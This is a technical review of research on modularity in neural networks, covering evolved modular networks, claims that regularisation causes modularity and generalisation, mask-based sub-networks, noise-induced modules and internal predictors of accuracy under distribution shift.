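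When Kashtan and Alon evolved networks toward a single goal, the networks had no clear modules. When they instead switched between related goals every 20 generations, the networks evolved one module for each side of the input and a small final part that combined the two answers. Goals that change in this way are called modularly varying goals.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) uses a later version of the task, whose rules illustrate why separate parts help. Suppose a network has already evolved two separate modules.

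1. One unit near the output gives +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not. Another unit does the same for the right.
2. The output unit adds these two numbers and its own bias, and answers "yes" if the total is positive.
3. If the bias is −1, the total is positive only when both sides have an object, so the network computes AND.
4. If the bias is +1, the total is positive unless both sides are empty, so the network computes OR.

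Switching goals takes at most two mutations to a single bias, in a network with up to 129 weights and biases. In a network without modules, many units respond to both sides, so a mutation that corrects some answers tends to spoil others.

### Goals the networks had not met before

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, studied how circuits of logic gates evolve when their goal changes. A typical goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. Every 20 generations, the goal could change by swapping one XOR for EQ, which is true if the inputs are equal. After a few thousand generations, the circuits often adapted to a switch within one generation, using one or two mutations. Circuits evolved with a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. A typical mutation changed about 1% of the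 outputs outside its own module in the circuits evolved with changing goals, compared with 4% in the fixed-goal circuits.

Fast adaptation to familiar goals might just be memory, so Parter and colleagues also tried goals the circuits had never met. They mixed equal numbers of circuits from the two kinds of evolution and let them compete. If the new goal recombined familiar parts, descendants of the varying-goal circuits took over in about 75% of runs. If one part was new, for example an AND in place of an XOR, they took over in about 70%. If the new goal was a random function, neither kind had an advantage. (In a second model, based on how RNA molecules fold, varying goals helped with new combinations but not with new parts.)

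The networks do generalise, but only to goals that split up in the same way as the old ones. A noisy MNIST digit isn't obviously a new combination of familiar sub-problems, so these results give little reason to expect modular perceptrons to handle noise better. Composite images with unseen pairs of digits would be a closer match to the new goals.

The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than necessary. When the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits made them lose their adaptability within a few tens of generations. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A 2012 review, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, concludes that this model confirms the simulation results and that modularity declines once goals stop varying.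 An ordinary MNIST perceptron has the same goal throughout training, so its weak clusters must have some other cause.

### A cost for connections

Connections in a brain take material, energy and space, so natural selection should favour networks with fewer and shorter ones. Clune, Mouret and Lipson suggest that modules are a by-product of this pressure and could have evolved even if they did not help with new goals.

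Populations of 1,000 networks evolved on the retina task for 25,000 generations, always with the AND goal, in 50 runs. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

The adaptation test started with networks that had solved one goal perfectly and switched them to the other. All figures in the table are medians, except the share of trials in the third row.

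| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt, AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

Penalising networks for the length of their connections produced about as much modularity as the most effective goal switching, and combining the two produced more. The penalty also worked when Clune and colleagues based it on the number of connections instead of their length, and when they placed the inputs in random positions. Modules did not form when mutations were set to remove connections ten times as often as they added them, so selection against connections seems to be necessary.

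Modularity may not fully explain these large differences in adaptation speed. The networks with a connection cost also had fewer units and connections, so evolution had fewer values to tune. Clune and colleagues suggest this as one reason for these networks' better accuracy. The cost also still applied after the switch, so it could have directly sped up the second round of evolution. A better test would compare networks with the same number of connections but different modularity, and would remove the cost after the switch. Suitable networks probably exist, because a separate search found perfect solutions with many combinations of cost and modularity.

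### From regularisation to generalisation

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses these experiments to explain why ordinary regularisation works. Its argument has three steps:

1. Dropout, pruning, and L1 and L2 regularisation make networks more modular.
2. Modular networks adapt faster to related tasks.
3. Unseen data is like a related task, so modular networks do better on it.

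The post concludes that regularisation improves generalisation because it produces modules. It describes itself as exploratory, and it's worth testing each step separately.

There is good evidence that dropout makes networks more modular. It lowers the n-cut of MNIST perceptrons, and Lange and colleagues found that it greatly increased their measure of modularity. The post's explanation is that random failures favour redundancy, and that redundant systems have to be modular. The second claim is doubtful, because a unit could also become less vulnerable to failures by drawing on more units elsewhere in the network, which would make the network less modular.

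The post is partly wrong about L1 and L2 penalties. It cites Filan and colleagues, but in their pruned MNIST perceptrons these penalties did not lower the n-cut, and they made the networks less clusterable relative to shuffled versions. The post's comparison with connection costs is also imprecise, because Clune and colleagues' cost depends on which connections exist and how long they are, while L1 and L2 depend on the size of the weights.

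The second step is true of the evolved networks, with the reservation about their size. But the post also says that modular networks do better on related goals "despite never training on them". The experiments don't show this, because they measure generations of further evolution after the switch.

Modularity could not have helped before that further evolution began. Two networks that both solve AND perfectly give the same answer to every pattern, so they are equally accurate on OR when the goal switches. If half the patterns on each side contain an object, both networks are right 50% of the time, however their units are connected. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* draws a related distinction between networks that must mutate after each change of goal and a single network that has to work under several conditions.

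The third step fails for a similar reason. A perceptron tested on shifted digits gets no further training, so how fast it could adapt doesn't matter. The tasks also differ, because the retina networks get the same images with new correct answers, while the perceptron gets new images and still has to name the digit. The retina networks evolve on all 256 possible patterns, so the experiment has no unseen data and cannot have an in-distribution gap.

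The MNIST results also count against the idea that networks usually generalise because they have modules. In the perceptrons trained on random labels and those trained with L1, clusterability and generalisation each occurred without the other. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, write that a theoretical explanation of how modularity improves generalisation "remains elusive".

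### New combinations without further training

A better test of the post's conclusion requires networks to produce new combinations without adapting first. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *How evolution learns to generalise*, using simulated gene networks in which genes raise or lower each other's activity through weighted interactions. Each target was a pattern of gene activity with four parts, and each part had two possible forms. They evolved the networks on three targets in turn, from a set of eight that combined the same parts in different ways. They then kept the interactions fixed, started the genes at random levels of activity, and recorded which patterns developed.

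Changing goals did not lead the networks to produce the whole set of patterns at any switching rate. At intermediate rates, the networks produced the three training targets and, less often, three new patterns from the set. As evolution continued, they overfitted, matching the training targets better and the whole set worse.

Adding noise to the targets or an L2 penalty on the interactions helped slightly. With noise, the test error fell to 0.34 before rising again. With a moderate L1 penalty, the test error fell to zero and the networks produced all eight patterns. If the L1 penalty was too strong, the networks learned nothing.

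This is the strongest support for the post's conclusion, since regularisation clearly improved performance on unseen combinations. But Kouvaris and colleagues chose targets whose parts vary independently, so any interaction between two parts could only reflect a coincidence among the three training targets. Separating the parts was therefore almost certain to help, as it was with the artificial data of Watanabe and colleagues. MNIST digits don't divide into independent parts, so there may be no clearly useless connections for a penalty to remove.

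### The AI Safety Camp project

The *Selection Theorems* sequence introduced by Callum McDougall (2022) describes a research project on what makes networks modular. The project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, with John Wentworth as mentor. The team hoped to prove theorems about when training produces modules.

A change from one goal to another is defined as modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, whose weights and biases differ only within a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the network's parameters, training has to search only a tenth as many dimensions after the switch. One reader objected that a large network may need only a tenth of its parameters to achieve either goal, so we could call that tenth the module and almost any change would count as modular.

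The team then tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result on the retina task and mostly failed. Their networks did not become modular with either fixed or changing goals, even when they varied the mutation rate, population size and method of selection. They didn't copy the original selection method exactly, so this isn't decisive, and Clune and colleagues did find modules with changing goals. But other simulations have had similar trouble:

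- *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity with alternating targets, whatever the settings.
- *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produced modules when mutations multiplied the interactions by random numbers, but not when mutations added random numbers to them.

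The team's explanation was that switching repeatedly between the same two goals rewards any network that is good at that switch, whether or not it is modular. Parter and colleagues had found a similar effect with some pairs of unrelated goals whose solutions are only a few mutations apart. Circuits evolved on such a pair adapted quickly at each switch without becoming modular, but did poorly on new goals. The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random from a large set that shares the same sub-problems, so that the network never trains on the same goal twice.

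### Attempts with gradient descent

Most of this evidence comes from evolution, but perceptrons normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. The Safety Camp team suggested giving a network pairs of MNIST digits and having it predict $ax+by$, with $a$ and $b$ changing during training, instead of always predicting the sum $x+y$.

A reader tried this on a small scale. The network trained for 100 epochs, with new random whole numbers between −8 and 8 for $a$ and $b$ every 10 epochs, and ordinary addition for the last 10. To measure separation, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other, and compared the network's activity before ($v$) and after ($w$) using

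$$\frac{|v-w|}{\sqrt{|v|\,|w|}}.$$

If a network has separate parts for the two digits, replacing one digit should leave much of the activity unchanged, giving a lower score. The score averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, over about four runs each. This suggests that changing goals has some effect under gradient descent too. However, the reader reported no accuracies, and activity might also change less in a network that had learned the digits less well. One or two runs with changing goals failed completely.

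Connection costs have been easier to apply in other settings. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train networks to move around simple simulated worlds. As the connection cost increased, separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement consistently emerged. At still higher costs, the networks used only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* goes further and tests trained networks on unseen regions of the input, which the next section covers.

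### Modules and broad minima

The Safety Camp team suggested another reason why modular networks might generalise. Training ends near a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. A minimum is broad if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and many researchers suspect that networks in broad minima generalise better. The team expected modular solutions to have broader minima, and reported that this intuition "seems to hold up" in experiments with simple networks on the retina task. They gave no figures and asked others to replicate the result.

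It isn't obvious why separating a network into parts should broaden its minima. Take two weights, and let $p$ and $q$ be their distances from the minimum. If the weights act independently, the loss might rise as $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2)$. If they interact, it might rise as $\tfrac12(p^2+q^2+1.6pq)$. Small random changes raise the loss by the same amount on average in both cases, because the extra term averages to zero. But the area within which the loss stays below a given level is about 1.7 times larger when the weights interact, because a change in one can partly offset a change in the other. So if modular networks do have broader minima, the cause is probably something that comes with modularity, such as having fewer weights that affect the loss.

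Breadth is also an unreliable guide in ReLU perceptrons like those trained on MNIST. The rescaling that can change a perceptron's n-cut without changing its outputs also changes the breadth of its minimum. If rescaling makes a unit's outgoing weights ten times smaller, a small fixed change to one of them has ten times the effect. A correlation between breadth and clusterability could therefore come from differences in weight scale that don't affect accuracy on ordinary or shifted digits.

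## Modular networks tested on a different distribution

No published study appears to have measured the clusterability of perceptrons and then tested the same networks on both ordinary and shifted data. Some researchers have tested supposedly modular perceptrons on shifted digits without measuring how clustered the networks were. Others have measured modules or built them in, but on tasks simpler than digit recognition.

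### Masks and misleading colours

Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) come closest to a direct test in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*. They trained perceptrons and convolutional networks on two altered versions of MNIST. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour correlates with its class in the training images, but the test images reverse this correlation, so a network that relies on colour will do well in training and badly on the test. Rotated MNIST uses the digit's angle instead of its colour.

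Their method learns a mask that keeps some of the weights and removes the others. Each weight has a number $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a training step uses it. Two penalties act on these probabilities:

$$S_1=\sum_p\Bigl(\sum_i\pi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad S_2=\sum_p\sqrt{\sum_i\pi_i^2}.$$

The outer sums run over the units $p$, and the inner sums over each unit's outgoing weights. Ashok and colleagues want $S_1$ to make units specialise by limiting how many later units each one feeds. $S_2$ tends to remove all of a unit's outgoing weights together, which should leave only the units that several later units use. After training, they round the mask to 0s and 1s to get a sub-network.

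Lowering one penalty can raise the other. Suppose two units have four possible outgoing weights each, and the mask keeps four of the eight. If all four belong to one unit, $S_1$ is 16 and $S_2$ is 2. If each unit keeps two, $S_1$ falls to 8 but $S_2$ rises to 2.83. Neither penalty depends on whether a weight connects units in the same group or in different groups, so a network could have a low penalty without being clusterable.

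The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted test images. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method that uses several training sets to try to find features that predict the label in the same way in all of them.

| Network | Training | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, with mask | Rotated MNIST | Rotated MNIST, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Ordinary | 34.27 | 36.91 | 94.45 | 95.43 |
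| MLP | IRM | 72.58 | 75.59 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 35.23 | 38.20 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Convolutional | IRM | 67.69 | 71.88 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

The mask helped in all eight comparisons, but its gains were small compared with those from IRM. On Colored MNIST, IRM raised the perceptron's accuracy by 38 points, while the mask raised it by about three. Ashok and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they don't report the number of runs or how much the results varied, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. They also don't report accuracy on unshifted test images, so we can't calculate the ID–OOD gap.

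A bigger problem is that the mask removes weights and the experiment has no comparison with ordinary pruning, so the gains might come from having fewer weights rather than from modules. The researchers trained for modularity and tested on images that partly recombined familiar parts, pairing known shapes with known colours in new proportions. The experiment is not evidence about clusterability because nobody measured it.

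The idea of using a mask came from *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), which found that networks biased towards a misleading feature still contain unbiased sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues observed these modules in a trained network rather than training for them. In one experiment on a ten-class coloured MNIST, they searched for a sub-network that recognises digits by shape. They used images from the same distribution as the shifted test set, so the result shows that a good sub-network exists, but not that we could find it without such images.

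The mask search may also help to create the modules it finds. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) cites an earlier result that masking random, untrained weights can give non-trivial accuracy, and that this works best on MNIST. The paper argues that trained networks are less likely to contain useful sub-networks by accident. Even so, a mask that succeeds on MNIST is weaker evidence of a pre-existing module than one that succeeds on a harder task.

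Zhang and colleagues also propose a practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, which trains the full network, searches for a sub-network, and retrains that sub-network from its original initial weights. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that this fails on composite images where the misleading feature predicts the label perfectly during training. The network completely ignored the other half of the image, and the sub-networks did no better than chance. The method seems to work only if the misleading feature is sometimes wrong during training, for example in 10% of cases.

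Later research has continued to use masks. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) freezes a trained network's weights and learns a mask over them, aiming to avoid misleading features without labels identifying the images that contain them. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) still describes the evidence for functional modules in neural networks as mixed.

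### How noise can separate a network

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) examine the connections themselves. Their starting point is that the firing of a biological neuron varies more when the neuron is more active. They imitate this by adding random noise to each hidden unit, with variance

$$\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha},$$

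where $h$ is the unit's activity. When $\alpha$ is 0, the noise has the same size whatever the activity. When $\alpha$ is 1 the noise is like that of a Poisson process, and when $\alpha$ is 2 its typical size is proportional to the activity.

The perceptrons had three hidden layers of 32 units, four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different random function of just one input, so the task had four separate parts. Without noise, or with constant noise, the networks solved the task by mixing the inputs and later separating them. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, their connections split into four groups, one for each input.

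To see why, we can calculate how much error the noise adds at the next layer:

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{j,i}W_{ji}^2\,|h_i|^{\alpha}.$$

Here $W_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the activity drops out and $\Delta L$ is an L2 penalty, which mixing doesn't necessarily increase. If $\alpha$ is 2, mixing can increase $\Delta L$ substantially. Suppose two units have to pass on two independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If each unit carries one number, the averages of $h^2$ for the two units add up to 0.67. One unit could instead carry the sum of the numbers and the other the difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$ so that the outgoing weights stay the same size.

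In a linear network, mixing leaves this total at 0.67. But the difference is often negative, and a ReLU unit only passes on positive values. The unit therefore needs a bias of $1/\sqrt2$ to keep its activity from falling below zero, which raises the total to 1.17. The same noise then adds 75% more error to the mixed network than to the separated one. This agrees with a control experiment in which linear networks without biases did not become modular.

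Qian and colleagues turn this expression into a penalty that works without noise. Their weighted-activity (WA) regulariser adds up $W_{ji}^2h_i^2$ over all layers and also produced four clear groups. Penalising activity alone separated the inputs too, but left some units permanently inactive. An ordinary L2 penalty didn't separate the inputs.

Dropout counts as noise of this kind. If a unit with activity $h$ switches off with probability $p$, the average squared disturbance is $ph^2$, which grows with activity as it does when $\alpha$ is 2. Dropout with a probability of 5% also made the connections modular. This may partly explain why dropout lowers the n-cut of MNIST perceptrons, although their task doesn't have four obvious parts.

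The researchers measure modularity from the similarity between units' incoming weights instead of using the n-cut. For each layer, they scale every unit's incoming weights to unit length, ignore their signs, and compute the cosine similarity between units, which is 1 when two units have the same pattern of inputs and 0 when they share none. They use these similarities as the edge weights of a graph and calculate the eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian. Four nearly separate groups give four eigenvalues near 0, followed by a jump to values near 1, and the size of the jump is the modularity score. In the first layer, the scaling step also keeps the score from changing when ReLU units are rescaled, which can change the n-cut.

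### Robustness to noise inside the network

Qian and colleagues trained networks with either the WA or the L2 penalty, then added noise to the hidden units during testing, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$. With enough training examples, the WA networks had lower error than the L2 networks. This advantage appeared at about the same number of training examples as modules did in the WA networks.

Their explanation is that a mixed network often depends on irrelevant inputs in ways that cancel out. For example, one path might add $x_2$ to the first output while another subtracts it. Noise in the two paths makes the cancellation inexact. A modular network has no such paths, so it avoids this source of error.

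This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the modules from that of the penalty. The WA penalty approximates the error that the noise causes, so we would expect it to make networks robust even without clusters. The amount of training data could also improve robustness and modularity independently. A fairer test would include networks with equally clear modules but no WA penalty.

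The noise also isn't a distribution shift in the usual sense, because it affects the hidden units, not the inputs. Noise in an image would reach the relevant inputs of every module. Qian and colleagues did not test these networks, whose modules formed during training, on inputs from a new region. They used networks with built-in modules for that test.

### Learning two quadrants from the other two

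The task was to compute a bell-shaped function of two numbers, called a two-dimensional Gaussian:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)}.$$

The networks trained on points inside the unit circle where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, which covers two opposite quadrants. The other two quadrants were the shifted test set. Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of network:

- The modular network processes each input in its own block, with all connections between the blocks fixed at zero, and then combines the two results.
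- The fully connected network has the same number of units and layers but no missing connections.
- The bottleneck network is shaped like the modular one, but its first hidden layer receives both inputs.

The modular network's error on the new quadrants nearly matched its error on the training quadrants. The other two networks had a large gap between these errors. Qian and colleagues plot the errors but do not give the values.

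The modular network can only compute functions of roughly the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)]$, where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the blocks and $\chi$ is the part that combines them. At the test point $(0.5,-0.5)$, the correct answer is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. This pair is not in the training data, but the first block has processed 0.5 in training points such as $(0.5,0.5)$, and the second has processed −0.5 in points such as $(-0.5,-0.5)$. If both blocks have learned to square their inputs, their sum is 0.5 at all three points, and $\chi$ already gives the right answer for 0.5.

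The training data put no such constraint on a fully connected network, which could learn the correct function plus any function that is zero in the training quadrants, such as the larger of 0 and $-x_1x_2$. This adds 0.25 to the answer at the test point without changing the training error. A fully connected network could also represent the modular solution by setting some weights to zero, but nothing in the training favours that solution. The bottleneck network's failure suggests that a narrow shape isn't enough, and that the inputs need to stay separate.

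Even the modular network could fit the training data in another way. Each block could square its input but keep the sign, so that −0.5 becomes −0.25, and the final part could compute $e^{-2|s|}$ from the sum $s$. This gives the right answer whenever the inputs have the same sign. At $(0.5,-0.5)$, the sum is 0 and the output is 1 instead of 0.37. Over the two new quadrants, this solution has a mean squared error of about 0.06, which is no better than always giving the average answer.

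About two or three in 20 modular networks learned a solution of this kind. When Qian and colleagues varied how much of the circle the training data covered, they dropped the five highest and five lowest errors from each set of 20 networks before averaging, so their averages describe a typical modular network and exclude these failures. By this measure, the modular networks had learned the whole function once the training data covered half the circle, while the others got close only when it covered almost all of the circle.

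The researchers found the same pattern with functions made from random sine waves, where the training and test regions were random patches. In both tasks, the test inputs were new combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ values that had mostly occurred individually in training. Neither the modular network nor the others would have learned what to output for a value absent from training, such as $x_1 = 3$.

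### How much data modules save

Boopathy and colleagues give a theoretical reason why built-in modules help. They find that on tasks with a modular structure, the number of training examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the task's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities that determine its inputs. The number a modular network needs does not grow. They also develop a learning rule that helps modular networks use this advantage, and report that it improves accuracy on high-dimensional modular tasks, both in and out of distribution.

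Qian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks that know the task's structure in advance. If one function of one input takes $m$ examples to learn, $D$ separate functions should also take about $m$, because every example gives information about all of them. However, a network that has to discover the structure needs on the order of

$$D\,m^D$$

examples. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, it must compare nearby points in which that input differs, and nearby points become rare as $D$ grows. With $m=10$ and $D=4$, and ignoring constant factors, this is the difference between 10 examples and 40,000. Experiments with the WA penalty showed the same exponential growth in the data needed for modules to appear.

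The clusters in ordinary MNIST perceptrons emerge during training, so these networks don't get the reduction in training data that Boopathy and colleagues describe. Any method that relies on discovering modules also has a practical difficulty, because a dataset large enough to reveal the modules may already cover most of the combinations they would have helped with.

### Combinations of known distortions

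The results above come mostly from artificial functions, but built-in modules can also help with images. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on clean images and on six distortions: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted brightness, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six distortions. One of the three datasets was EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST with 47 classes of handwritten characters.

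Their modular network has one module per distortion. They first train a network on clean images and freeze it, then train each module to undo a single distortion in one of the hidden layers. If a test image is both blurred and inverted, they switch on both modules. This network had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of distortions on a dataset of faces, where another method was marginally better.

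The comparison favours the modular network, though, because it requires a list of the distortions in each test image, and the ordinary networks don't get one. The ordinary networks still did far better than chance on pairs of distortions, but rarely on combinations of five or six. The results also varied a lot between training runs, and Mason and colleagues chose one run of three for each dataset to show "the most pedagogical results".

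Much of the variation came from where the modules were placed. The researchers tried each position in the network and kept the one with the best accuracy on single distortions. Placement can greatly affect accuracy on combinations of distortions even when it barely affects accuracy on single ones, so the in-distribution gap would be a poor guide to the ID–OOD gap here.

The modules in this experiment specialise in distortions, not in parts of a character. If an ordinary perceptron is trained only on clean digits, nothing in that training would lead it to develop a module for removing blur, however clusterable the network is.

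### Whether this carries over to MNIST

Modular networks have succeeded most clearly on tasks that divide into known parts, when the test recombines those parts. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie note in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) that the case for modular networks rests largely on the belief that real data comes from parts that interact only sparsely. A single handwritten digit doesn't obviously fit this description. A 3 and an 8 can look nearly the same on the right, so a module that saw only the right half couldn't tell them apart.

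Most of the usual shifts don't recombine familiar parts either. Rotating a digit changes what appears in every region of the image, and noise can affect every pixel. Keeping the modules separate can't fix this, because each module would still get inputs unlike those it trained on, much like a block in the Gaussian task that receives a value of 3.

Even if digits have useful parts, MNIST may not have enough images for a network to learn them. With only two examples per dimension, the formula $Dm^D$ gives about 49,000 examples for 12 dimensions and 106,000 for 13, so MNIST's 60,000 training images would be enough for 12 dimensions but not 13. This estimate is very rough, because it ignores constant factors and assumes that each part depends on one number. But it suggests that the weak clusters in MNIST perceptrons are unlikely to reflect the clean separation that helped in the Gaussian task.

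Coloured digits are a better candidate, since colour and shape are separate parts of the image. But a network could process colour and shape in two separate clusters and still rely on the wrong one. If colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, training favours using colour in a clusterable network as much as in any other. Avoiding this requires other evidence that colour is unreliable, which IRM gets by comparing several training sets.

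The task from Filan and colleagues in which a network adds two digits shown in a composite image fits the theory best. It has the form $\chi[\psi_1+\psi_2]$, where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ each read one digit and $\chi$ takes the last digit of the sum. A network with a separate block for each digit could therefore add a 7 and an 8 correctly without having been trained on that pair.

However, success would depend on which pairs were missing from training. Suppose the network trains only on pairs where both digits are below 5 or both are 5 or above. The left block could represent every digit of 5 or above as one too high, and the right block could represent it as one too low. These errors would cancel in every training pair, so a 7 and an 8 would still give 5. But every mixed pair would be wrong. For example, a 7 on the left and a 2 on the right would give 0 instead of 9. The network would have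 two completely separate modules and perfect accuracy on the training distribution, but zero accuracy on the shifted one.

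## Other internal measurements that track accuracy under shift

Researchers have compared several internal measurements of networks with accuracy on shifted data, but they have not done this for the n-cut. Three studies measured a network's position among other networks, the shape of its activity, and the paths that carry its computation. Their methods would also suit weight clusters. Their results show how hard it is to improve on a much simpler predictor, accuracy on ordinary test data.

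### Groups of networks joined by straight lines

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for clusters of whole networks rather than clusters of units. They studied fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, 100 for each of two tasks and 48 for a third. Copies for the same task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, for the two tasks with 100 copies, the initial weights of the output layer.

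If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the lists of weights of two copies, the networks on the straight line between them are

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The copies are linearly connected if the loss along this line is never higher than at its ends. The barrier between two points is the most that the loss between them rises above a straight-line interpolation of their losses. Juneja and colleagues use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. For example, suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. There is no barrier between the ends, but the loss at the third point is 0.2 higher than at the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

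They computed this gap for every pair of copies on ordinary validation data, then used spectral clustering to divide the copies into two clusters.

| Task | Score | Larger cluster, ordinary data | Smaller cluster, ordinary data | Larger cluster, shifted data | Smaller cluster, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
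| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The two MNLI clusters differ in accuracy by half a point on ordinary data and 20 points on shifted data, with ID–OOD gaps of 54 and 74 points. The shifted pairs use the same words in both sentences, as in "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". A network that only checks for shared words would wrongly label the second sentence as following from the first, and the 12 copies in the smaller cluster seem to do roughly this.

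However, the second sentence never follows from the first in this test, so a network could improve its score just by answering "no" more often. Juneja and colleagues found that copies with higher scores tended to do worse on similar pairs where the answer is "yes". Some of the 20 points may therefore come from more frequent "no" answers rather than better handling of grammar.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differ by 7 standard deviations on ordinary data but only 2.4 on shifted data, so they may mostly separate better copies from worse ones. The smaller CoLA cluster is a single network. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer initial training, didn't form clear clusters.

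Juneja and colleagues also tried simpler predictors. Sharpness, or how narrow a minimum is, predicted accuracy on the shifted MNLI pairs poorly. Clustering the copies by the ordinary distance between their weights was about as informative as clustering them by the convexity gap, so barriers may not be what matters.

Before applying this method to perceptrons, researchers would have to match up the networks' hidden units. If B1 and B2 in the small example network are hidden units, swapping them along with their later connections turns the matched arrangement into the crosswise one without changing the network's function or its n-cut of 0.2. But halfway along the line between these two networks, all four weights are 0.5 and the n-cut is 1.0. Perceptrons trained from different random weights could be far apart only because their hidden units are in a different order. The BERT copies all started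 from the same weights, and a standard matching method left their units in the original order.

### The effective dimension of a network's activity

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using five architectures and two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW. They trained 48 networks for each combination of architecture and algorithm, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (which shrinks weights, much like an L2 penalty) and three seeds. Training accuracy was always above 99%, and test accuracy was between 88% and 95%.

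The researchers used CIFAR-100 as the shifted data, since its 100 classes don't appear in CIFAR-10. The networks had no outputs for these classes, so the researchers froze each network up to its last hidden layer and trained a new linear output layer on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of this layer measures how useful the network's features are for new classes. An ID–OOD gap, by contrast, uses accuracy measured without further training.

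The last hidden layer turns each image into a point, so the images of a class form a cloud. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary, with more weight on variation that makes the classes harder to separate. The calculation starts by drawing a random vector $t$ with independent standard normal entries. For each class $\mu$, it then finds the point in the cloud that matters most for separating the classes along $t$. Let $s_\mu(t)$ be the difference between that point and its average over many draws of $t$. If the classes vary in unrelated directions, the effective dimension is

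$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{s_\mu(t)\cdot t}{\lVert s_\mu(t)\rVert}\right)^2\right],$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. If every cloud is a line, $s_\mu(t)$ always lies along it and the average is 1. If every cloud is a five-dimensional ball, $s_\mu(t)$ can line up with five components of $t$ and the average is 5.

The table gives correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100, from a conference poster by Chou and colleagues. They measured test accuracy and effective dimension on CIFAR-10.

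| Architecture | Test accuracy, SGD | Effective dimension, SGD | Test accuracy, AdamW | Effective dimension, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG19 | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Networks with a lower effective dimension did worse on the new classes in every row of the table. Test accuracy was sometimes a strong predictor too, but the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others, so we couldn't use it without already knowing the sign.

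A lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a low dimension rely too heavily on a small set of features that suit the training classes but not the new ones. The relationship only holds among trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly. Mixing accurate and inaccurate networks could have hidden the relationship or even reversed it.

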